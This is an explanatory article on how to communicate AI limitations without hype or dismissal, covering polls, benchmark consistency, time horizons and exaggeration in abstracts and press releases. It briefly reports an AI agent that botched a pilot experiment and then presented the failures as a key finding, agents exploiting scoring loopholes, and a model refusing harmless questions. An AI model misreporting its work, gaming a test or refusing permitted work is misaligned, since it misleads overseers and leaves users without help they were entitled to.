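# Communicating AI limitations without producing either hype or dismissal

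## Limitations, hype, dismissal and calibrated trust

Communicating AI limitations means telling people what an artificial intelligence system cannot do, what it does only some of the time, and what nobody has tested it on. AI companies do this when they release a model, researchers when they publish test results, and journalists when they report on either. The subject draws on risk communication, the older study of how doctors, climate scientists and statisticians explain uncertain facts to the public. Much of the evidence about wording comes from those fields rather than from studies of AI.

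Reports on AI can lead readers to expect too much of a system and give it work it will do badly, or to expect too little and ignore a useful tool or a real danger. The newsletter Understanding AI describes both views, contrasting the many people at a Berkeley conference who expected human-level AI soon with skeptics who think AI is practically useless. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lists poor communication with users about a product's limitations among the causes of AI failures, along with inadequate testing.

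### What counts as a limitation

In *LLLMs*, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched about 250,000 papers and found 14,648 that discuss the limitations of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Reasoning came up most often, followed by generalization (coping with material unlike the training data), hallucination (presenting invented things as fact), bias and security. Knowing the topic gives a reader little to act on, because "hallucination" could mean one invented citation in three or one in ten thousand. Sorting limitations by their consequences is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a system.

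Some tasks are impossible for any AI system, and *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) gives them a category in its classification of AI failures by where they arise. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, mentions software that supposedly predicts criminality from a person's voice or physical features. If the data contain no information about the answer, more data will not help, and the right advice is not to use the system.

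Unreliability calls for different advice. When a system often does a task well but sometimes gets it wrong, the user needs to know how often it errs and whether the errors are easy to catch. Sometimes the errors also follow a pattern. For example, Thais cites research showing that a tool for predicting disease from medical images may not carry over from one hospital to another. A single accuracy figure would hide this pattern and be close to useless to a doctor at the second hospital, who needs to know that the tool's performance may depend on where it is used.

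A system can also do its job competently and still do something unwanted. Thais reports that image generators in 2022 showed gender and skin-tone biases in response to neutral prompts. The pictures were otherwise good. This kind of bias is a tendency rather than a gap in ability, and a test of ability alone may miss it.

Finally, there may be no evidence either way. If a developer tests a model only in English, an honest report would say that nobody knows how well it performs in Tamil. Writers can easily misrepresent this kind of limitation. A critic might report that the model can't do something when it was only untested, and a product page might leave out the lack of testing, so readers assume the model can do it.

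### Hype and dismissal

Most definitions of hype concern the claim itself. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) quotes the researcher Placani, who defines hype as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". Thais counts as hype any description of an AI system that lacks support from experiment or rigorous theory. A peer reviewer can check for that support, but this test can miss how a claim affects readers' beliefs. An unsupported claim may turn out to be true. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would soon solve major open problems in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026. A well-supported claim can also leave readers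 with a false belief, as when they assume that an AI system with a high exam score can do the corresponding job.

It seems better to define hype and dismissal by what a report leads readers to believe. A report is hype if it leads them to overestimate what AI can do, and dismissal if it leads them to underestimate what AI can do or the harm it can cause. Applying these definitions requires knowing what the system can do. For a task with good test results, one can ask readers what they now expect of the system and compare their answers with those results. For claims about the next decade, one usually can't make that comparison, and calling a report "hype" or "dismissal" often means little more than disagreeing with it.

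A statement's tone does not show whether it is hype. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, quotes a 2017 headline, "Facebook Shuts Down AI Robot After It Creates Its Own Language", which is frightening and exaggerates what the software could do. Vice, introducing an interview with the technology scholar Lee Vinsel, calls this sort of doom-laden talk "criti-hype". But a frightening report is not hype if tests have demonstrated the danger it describes.

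Bowman focuses on dismissal by researchers. In one example, BERT, a language model from 2018, scored slightly worse than chance on a test of commonsense reasoning, while DeBERTa, a newer model with a very similar design, scored 96%. Someone who cited the BERT result in 2021 as a weakness of "language models" would have reported a true finding but badly misled readers about the field.

Readers hold separate beliefs about an AI system's capability and its risk, and a report can lead them to overestimate or underestimate either one. The bottom two examples in the table are invented.

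| | Readers overestimate the risk | Readers underestimate the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Readers overestimate capability** | The headline about Facebook's robot and its private language | Elon Musk in 2015, calling self-driving "almost...a solved problem" |
| **Readers underestimate capability** | An article that calls an accurate cancer-screening tool both worthless and deadly | "It's just autocomplete, so it needs no safeguards" |

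Musk's remark, which Thais quotes, both hypes the capability and dismisses the risk, since people who think a car can already drive itself will worry less about letting it. Thais argues that funders who expect quick returns give developers reason to exaggerate their progress and play down safety and reliability. The remark about autocomplete dismisses both capability and risk. This combination worries Bowman most, because people who think language models are weak will not prepare for what stronger ones might do.

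### Two true sentences that can mislead

The claim that AI "only predicts the next word" is right about how a language model writes. The model computes how likely each possible next word (or piece of a word) is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) describes a survey in which only 28% of respondents correctly answered that a chatbot guesses which words should come next. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten replies, and 6% that a human in the background writes each answer. Regular users did no better, at 27% correct. For anyone who imagines a database, the claim is a real correction because it explains how a fluent answer can cite a source that does not exist.

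Saying that AI "only" predicts words is misleading because it treats a description of how the system produces text as a limit on what that text can achieve. Morning Consult's *Mistrust and Misunderstanding* (2023) quotes a commentator named Auchincloss, who said of AI that "It can't reason about the world. It is a word prediction algorithm." His second sentence doesn't establish the first. Bowman addresses an academic version of this mistake. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained purely on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Bowman accepts the argument if "meaning" is the relation between language and a world outside it, but says this doesn't tell us how well the system will perform on tasks that take place wholly in language, such as translation. Nor does the argument justify strong predictions about models with other training on top of word prediction, and Todd lists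 reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, among the main drivers of recent progress. Models write their answers a piece of a word at a time, and Todd reports that by September 2026 they had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems.

Writers can explain why AI models make mistakes without implying that the models are stupid or that their abilities have a fixed limit. For example, Fortune (2024) explained that predicting the most plausible next word lets models give sophisticated responses on almost any topic but also makes them vulnerable to errors.

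A different problem with "AI can make mistakes" is that most people already know it. Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of these, 74% agreed that even a definitive answer from an AI might be wrong, and 53% said they had seen a wrong answer that sounded real. People were much less sure about when errors happen. Only 51% rejected the claim that AI will always tell the truth if the prompt is well written, and 49% rejected the claim that it makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad way. In both cases, most of the rest chose the middle option rather than agreeing.

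The public, then, lacks information about how often AI systems err and under what conditions, and the sentence provides none. It is equally true of a system that errs once in ten thousand answers and of one that errs in every other answer. Readers may therefore dismiss it as boilerplate and keep trusting the unreliable system, or take it seriously and give up on the reliable one.

### Calibrated trust

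Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable a system is on the task at hand. The same model may deserve great confidence in translating a letter and very little in counting the people in a photograph. The same person can show both overreliance, which means accepting a system's wrong outputs, and underreliance, which means rejecting its right ones.

Lowering trust and calibrating it are different aims, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, and 9 of its 10 errors are among 12 questions about recent events. A user who accepts every answer accepts 10 wrong ones. If a stern general warning leads the user to reject half the answers more or less at random, they still accept about 5 wrong answers and reject about 45 right ones. A warning that the system is weak on recent events would instead let the user reject only those 12 answers, losing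 3 right ones and accepting 1 wrong one.

The stern warning halved the number of wrong answers that users accepted, so a researcher who counted only those would call it a success. A marketing team that raised trust and looked only at how many people now use the product would also call that a success. Measuring whether trust has become better calibrated requires comparing users' confidence or choices with which answers were right.

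The harm an error could do should affect how carefully people check an AI system's answers, but not what they are told about how often it errs. A pharmacist can believe that a system gets 999 doses in 1,000 right and still check every one, because a wrong dose could kill someone. One could reasonably argue that when the stakes are this high, it may be better to scare people a little too much. But telling the pharmacist that the system is usually wrong would add nothing, and the pharmacist would see within a week of using it that the claim was false.

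Bowman makes a similar point about critics. Researchers who worry about biased or harmful systems may be tempted to stress how little those systems can do, hoping that companies will stop using them. An operator who sees every day that the system works has little reason to believe them, and will then be less inclined to listen when they say that it harms people, even if that is true.

### What the public already believes

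Any report on AI reaches people who already have opinions about it. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults from June 2026. In it, 52% felt more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, 9% felt more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The concerned share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, rose to 52% in 2023, and has barely changed since. Adults under 30 are the exception, with their concerned share rising from 39% in 2024 to 55% now.

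The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens from February and March 2026. Only 17% expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next ten years, while 42% expected a negative one. Expectations varied widely by subject, with 57% expecting a positive impact on medical research and 19% on the economy. Despite this pessimism, 67% had used AI at least a few times in the past month.

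Poll results vary. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports on a survey by the nonprofit Fathom in which 40% said they were excited about AI, 23% concerned and 35% both. Pew asks about AI's growing use in daily life, which may prompt more worry than a question about AI in general, though differences in the samples could also matter.

None of these questions measures trust, and none shows whether people rate AI's abilities too high or too low. Someone may be concerned because they think AI is shoddy or good enough to take their job. Pew asked about concern, and its figure rose from 37% to 52%. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, reported these figures correctly but took the rise to mean that "the more people see of AI, the less they trust it", and described skepticism as skyrocketing, although nearly all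 of the rise had happened by 2023.

In June 2025, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) asked 4,831 US adults who had heard at least a little about AI how it had been described in what they heard and read. Of these, 22% said AI had been made a bigger deal than it really is, 38% said a smaller deal, and 38% said the description was about right. (Eileen Yam of Pew, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, gave the shares among all adults as 21%, 36% and 36%.) So the view that AI is overhyped is a minority one, at least in America. The answers don't show who is right, and "a bigger deal" could refer to how capable, dangerous or important AI is.

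Forecasts offer a rough check on beliefs about AI capability. Todd scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that the general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record at predicting world events) had underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario of very fast progress, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Writers therefore cannot assume that every audience errs in the same direction.

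### Who speaks, and what their audiences have to decide

AI companies know the most about their own models and have the most to gain from describing them favorably. They disclose what they know mainly through system cards, which report a model's tests, limits and risks at release. Business customers read these to decide whether to deploy the model and with what checks, and officials read them to decide whether the safeguards are adequate. Ordinary users mostly see the product itself, and many times a day they decide whether to accept one of its answers.

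Researchers write mainly for other researchers and for funders, who decide what to work on next. Those readers need to know which model a finding concerns, how old it is, and whether anyone has tried a newer one. Journalists write for people who won't read the research themselves and who want to know whether to ask a chatbot about a rash or what to demand of a politician. Thais notes that reporters may lack the technical background to describe a system accurately, even when its makers have described it precisely and truthfully.

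If a model that reads breast scans misses more tumours on images from older machines, the hospital buying it needs to know which machines are affected and the miss rate on each. Other researchers need to know whether the cause is image resolution or something in the training data. A patient needs to know whether a radiologist will also look at her scan.

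## What a test result shows about a model's limits

A failed test usually shows less about a model's limits than it seems to. Suppose a chatbot miscounts the coffee mugs in a photograph. The mistake might disappear on the next try, or it might recur every time the chatbot is shown that photograph. It might come from a setting the tester chose, or from a model that its developer has since replaced. Each possibility would justify a different claim about what AI can't do, and one photograph isn't enough to tell them apart.

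### Best performance and dependable performance

Most published scores give the share of questions a model gets right on a single try, and some count the best of several tries. Neither kind shows how often a model gets a task right every time, which a business needs to know before it stops checking the model's work. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built to measure this. The Google team wrote questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and kept only those that at least one leading model had gotten wrong. The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and the questions in each family differ only in details such as names or layout. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools.

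The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a family four times. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

Some drop is inevitable when every try must be right. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time and its tries are independent, meaning that an error on one doesn't change the chance of an error on the next. Its chance of getting five tries in a row right is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. A company that used such a model for five steps of every order would mishandle about one order in seven. For 16 tries, the chance falls to 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The real models managed 86% on 16 tries, so their errors can't have been independent.

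Two models could each get 97% of single answers right on a 100-question test but fail in different ways. One has a 3% chance of failing any question on each try, so over five tries it gets only about 86 questions right every time. The other always fails the same 3 questions, so it gets 97 right every time. GPT-6.2 Astra, the top scorer in Kelly and colleagues' test, is much closer to the second model. It was right on 97.8% of single tries and had a 97.5% chance of getting a question right four times out of four. If its errors had been independent, that chance would have been 91.5%.

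Errors repeat because their causes usually stay the same from one try to the next. If one key in a bunch is hidden behind another, it will still be hidden when the user asks again. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and asking again doesn't expose those errors. A second opinion from another company's model may not help either. In one family of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three questions had 11 wrong answers in total.

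A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail the three similar ones, which makes it harder to warn users about weak topics. "It's bad at counting" would describe few of these models well. But the broad category of a question still matters. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and the most common mistakes were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. Part of that share reflects what Kelly and colleagues chose to ask, since 58% of the questions had images. However, the nine best models were also less consistent on questions with images. They were fully consistent on 64% to 89% of those families, compared with 83% to 97% of text-only families.

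People working alone with pen and paper got 91% of the original questions right, below the best models' rate, even though Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that at least three of four people solved. It would therefore be misleading to report these results as AI failing questions that any child could answer. Nobody measured how consistent people would be over 16 answers. People and models also tended to struggle with different tasks, so how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to whether a model can do it. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects and reading text in pictures, where models were weak.

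The 3% error rate also doesn't show how often these models make mistakes on everyday requests, because the test used only questions that some model had already gotten wrong.

### Benchmark scores and real work

Real jobs come with vague instructions and scattered files, and they rarely have an answer key. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models some of its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, from October 2026, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data center research and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

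Epoch graded the results against the standard it applies to its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model, and the two leading models averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it.

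Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six newer models Epoch tested in November met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on Epoch's own tasks Astra averaged 65% and Fable scored 17 points higher.

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark results differ from performance at work. Designers often set a benchmark's difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by what people can do. They favor tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Models in the October round did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that called for judgment. When Claude Fable 5.1 designed a graphic from many examples of Epoch's style, it included too much information, while a human designer produced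 a simple chart.

Epoch's test covers only one organization and a handful of tasks, and it doesn't allow the help a colleague would normally give halfway through. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers drop the tasks that models have mastered, the results will keep showing failures however much the models improve.

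### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures what AI agents (models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) can do by how long the same tasks take people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, mostly pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

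The choice of a 50% success rate greatly affects the result. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data, puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for 50% success but only about 70 minutes for 80%. Both figures come from the same curve. The 70-minute figure is more relevant to someone deciding what work to delegate without checking it, though even an 80% success rate means one failure in five.

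A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes people. It is often misread as the time an agent can work alone, but agents usually finish much faster than people when they succeed. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. As in Kelly and colleagues' test, much depends on which task the user has.

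One of the measure's main developers, writing for METR (2026), listed other limits on what it shows. The estimates are imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to over 20 hours. A horizon also doesn't necessarily carry over to other kinds of work. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar, but those for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception. Nor can people delegate every task shorter than a model's horizon, because some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time.

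METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, though it might seem the obvious figure to give a cautious user. By one estimate, measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would put its 99% horizon at zero.

The measure also can't show where a model's limit lies if the model passes nearly every task. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed almost all of them. METR now warns on its page that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

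### Settings that make a test understate a model

A model's score depends partly on how the tester runs it. Many models have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before they answer. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at low and high effort and measured how often it got all 16 answers in a family right.

| Gemini 4 Carbon: families with all 16 answers right | Low effort | High effort |
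|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and rule-following | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| Whole test | 63.1% | 80.5% |

A tester who ran only the low setting would conclude that the model is unreliable at simple arithmetic and rule-following, even though the high setting nearly removes the problem. The weakness in vision barely changes, so it is more likely to be a real limit of the model. The size of the effect is hard to predict. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 35% at low effort to 68% at its highest, while another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, scored about the same at both.

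A test result also depends on whether the model could use tools. Kelly and colleagues allowed none, so their results describe models working unaided. The same model might avoid many mistakes in counting letters or sorting a list if it were in a product that can run code. Some failures are refusals rather than wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, and Kelly and colleagues counted these refusals as failures because the questions were harmless. Counting them as correct would raise its consistency score from 63% to about 67%. The refusals are a nuisance for users, but they don't show that the model would have gotten the answers wrong.

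Prompts and surrounding software can have similar effects. Before METR runs its main test, it tries each model on a small practice set, chooses the software that connects the model to its tools, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. Afterwards it checks whether the model had enough tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write. GPT-6 Astra skipped this kind of check when it ran a pilot experiment on other models for Epoch. Hong and colleagues report that it set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

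Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. METR looks for runs in which an agent exploited a scoring loophole instead of doing the task, and rescores them.

The right settings depend on what the tester wants to know. A tester studying what customers experience should use the product as customers do, including its default effort setting. Before claiming that a model lacks an ability altogether, a tester has to look for settings that might bring it out.

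### How fast a stated limit expires

Even a careful test describes only the models available when it was run. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects, such as animations, architectural drawings and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

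When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Eight months later, The Decoder reported a new record of 16.1%, for Claude Fable 5. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort. Manus was an agent product rather than a bare model, so the comparison isn't only between models. Still, the claim that AI could do almost none of this work, which was right in late 2025, is now badly wrong. On November 8, 2026, a reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' post was still citing 2.5% as the best agent's score.

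Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in many disciplines, have risen similarly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reported a top score of 8%. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The two scores aren't fully comparable, because Fable 5.2 had tools and the models in the original paper did not. An analysis that the paper cites also estimated that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong, so a perfect score would probably require matching wrong answers. The exam's makers have since issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, and scores on that version belong in a separate series. These differences make the size of the improvement uncertain, but they can't plausibly account for most of the rise from 8% to 74%.

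Forecasts can also become outdated sooner than expected. Using data up to April 2026, one research group forecast that models solving problems without writing out their reasoning would reach a 50% time horizon of 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes already, though the estimate is rough because the model solved so much of the test.

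METR's author considers the long-run trend, a doubling of the time horizon every six or seven months, more important than any single model's figure. On that trend, in about half a year models would succeed half the time at software tasks twice as long as today's 50% horizon. A limit reported without a date or a model's name may be out of date before most readers see it.

### "Failed in this test", "cannot" and "never will"

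These three claims need very different evidence. "Failed in this test" needs only an accurate record of which model the testers used, the date and settings, how many tries the model had, and how they scored it. The claim stays true after better models arrive, because it concerns a past event.

Saying that a model "cannot" do a task is a claim about everything the model might do, so one success refutes it. To support the claim, testers who are trying to make the model succeed must see it fail repeatedly across different prompts, tools and effort settings. Knowing why it fails also helps. "Cannot" would be wrong for most of the simple tasks in Humanity's First Exam, because the 12 best models solved nearly every task family at least once in 16 answers. That standard is generous, though, since a lucky guess might be right when the answer is a small number. The claim that a model cannot answer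 a particular question is better supported when the model failed it on all six tries, but only for the settings that Kelly and colleagues used.

Failures also differ in how much they show about a model's limits. Scale AI, which helped build the Remote Labor Index, examined the failed projects from the first round and found that 45.6% fell below a professional standard, while 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with video cut short or folders left empty. Poor drawings are some evidence that an agent can't draw well, but an empty folder shows only that the agent didn't deliver the work.

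Reports often turn a test result into a broader claim. In *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, Jones (2025) wrote of AI replacing people at work that the study "suggests the technology couldn't if it tried". But the agents in the study did attempt the work, and the best of them succeeded on a few projects. Mazeika, the study's lead researcher, was more careful, telling Tech Brew (2025) by email that agents couldn't currently automate people's jobs but that "things could look very different in five years". Because he said "currently", his claim stayed true as scores rose. Even the 41.3% score from November 2026 is for separate projects, not whole jobs.

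The claim that AI will never do a task covers systems nobody has built, so no number of failed tests can establish it. It needs an argument that would apply to any system, such as a mathematical proof or a demonstration that the data don't contain the answer. Such an argument could be made about the software that is supposed to detect criminality from a voice, but not about the projects in the Remote Labor Index, because a paid professional had already completed each one.

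## How reports come to overstate or understate AI

A misleading report about AI often begins with an accurate experiment. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives an invented example. Researchers ask GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, to diagnose patients without web search or other tools and without a chance to reason before it answers. The model does badly, and the researchers' abstract concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who sees the headline decides that no AI system can diagnose patients. Everyone involved may have acted in good faith, but the abstract left out which model the researchers tested and how, and nobody who read only the abstract could recover those details.

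### From the experiment to the abstract

Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to classify 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about AI in general rather than about specific models. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the tests. Where a model had a reasoning mode, 21.2% of the full papers and 2.2% of the abstracts disclosed whether it was on.

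The tested models also tended to lag behind the best ones available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's capability index, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. That figure relies on estimated test dates for most papers. Among the 746 papers that gave a test date and tested a model with an index score, the gap was 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the experiments, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions a newer model would overturn.

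Abstracts can overstate successes as well as failures. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used a language model to rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different parts of the text. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion section. The study covers academic research in general.

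*Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025) measures how boldly AI papers are worded separately from how strong their results are. The study used 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. For each paper, a language model wrote 30 new abstracts from the same methods and results, in styles from cautious to grandiose. A model then judged whether the real abstract made stronger claims than each rewrite. In a sample of these comparisons, the model agreed with the majority of human judges 88% of the time.

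Papers with bolder abstracts got more attention, but not better marks from reviewers, who assess the whole paper. Each extra point on a boldness scale from about −4.7 to 4.5 was associated with about 24 more citations and 3 more mentions in news outlets and blogs, after adjusting for reviewers' marks, year and subfield. The wording may not have caused the attention, since bold authors may work on more exciting subjects. Abstracts have become much bolder since 2023, and Qiu and colleagues attribute most of the rise to researchers who write with AI.

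### From the press release to the headline

Researchers have measured exaggeration best at the press release step, though in health research rather than AI. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 British universities issued in 2011, the original papers, and 668 news stories. It counted a press release or story as exaggerated if it went beyond the paper by giving more direct advice, turning a correlation into a cause, or applying animal results to people. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with press releases from 2014 and 2015.

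| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the press release did | News that exaggerated when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice, 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause, 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Cause, 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animals to humans, 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Animals to humans, 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

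The link between exaggeration in press releases and exaggeration in news appeared again for claims about causes and for animal studies, but not for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect their definition of exaggerated advice, because it counted a press officer's sensible reminder not to eat too much chocolate. The link is also only a correlation, and a scientist who oversells a result to the press office may oversell it directly to reporters too.

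Exaggeration often starts before the press office gets involved. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* examined 41 medical trials for "spin", wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. Press releases and news repeated the spin from 16 of the 17 abstracts that had it, but introduced spin for only 3 of the 24 that didn't.

Sumner and colleagues found little sign that careful wording reduces news coverage, a concern press officers might have. Reporters picked up 57% of the press releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues describe found that exaggerated press releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

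The best evidence comes from an experiment in *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019), which randomly assigned 312 press releases from nine press offices to different edits. Suggesting wording that matched the evidence raised the share of news headlines that matched the evidence from 52% to 56%. The effect was small partly because many press releases in the comparison group were already careful. In both groups, 55% of the press releases made the news.

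These rates may not carry over to AI. A company can announce a result on social media without a peer-reviewed paper for reporters to compare it with, and readers can repost the announcement within minutes.

### Pressures on researchers

Thais looks for the causes of hype inside the research community, since researchers decide how to test and describe a system. They often treat a benchmark as a measure of a broad skill, so a model that does well on a multiple-choice exam gains a reputation for understanding language. Thais also faults developers for testing systems in tidier conditions than real use, reporting predictions without their uncertainty, and ignoring experts in the fields they want to automate.

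Even specialists don't fully understand how large models work, which tempts them into grand language. DeepMind's researchers said AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go "without human knowledge", although people who knew the game had built the system. Competition for money and prestige adds to the temptation. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, cheated on an image-recognition benchmark to make its marketing more impressive.

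All of these causes lead to overstatement. Under Thais's definition of hype, only claims about what AI can do need evidence, but claims about what it can't do need evidence too. Thais wrote in 2024 that language models were "perhaps of limited practical utility" because of their flaws, which was itself a claim about performance. Understatement has ordinary causes as well. Gringras and Salahshoor mention slow publication and lack of access to newer models as possible reasons why researchers test old ones.

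In *NLP Meets the World*, Wilson (2025) names three obstacles that researchers in natural language processing, the field behind chatbots, face when they talk to the public, including vague terminology and unreasonable expectations. Specialists say a program "predicts" when it assigns a label to a text, but a listener may assume that anything that predicts must understand. Unreasonable expectations lead to disappointment, which can end support for useful work. Wilson recalls the funding cuts of the 1970s, when a British report found that AI had nowhere produced "the major impact that was then promised".

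The third obstacle is unethical conduct. In one recent case, researchers secretly deployed a chatbot on a Reddit forum to study how persuasive it was. Conduct like this can damage public trust in researchers even when they describe their systems accurately.

### The Erdős posts

In October 2025, OpenAI staff overstated a result by changing a few words. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists each as open or solved. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that the mathematician Mark Sellke posted about ten problems "listed as open" on which GPT-5 had found something. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

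Weil's post called the problems "previously unsolved", but they were only listed as open on Bloom's website. GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant he didn't know of a solution, and he called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). The Decoder printed the milder "misinterpretation". Weil deleted the post.

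The real finding was still useful. Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that solutions to Erdős's problems are scattered through decades of papers, so it can be very hard to tell whether a problem is open or mathematicians have forgotten the answer. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, gave GPT-5 no credit for finding them, writing that it had "simply scraped answers off the internet". Olson also took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was getting less clear.

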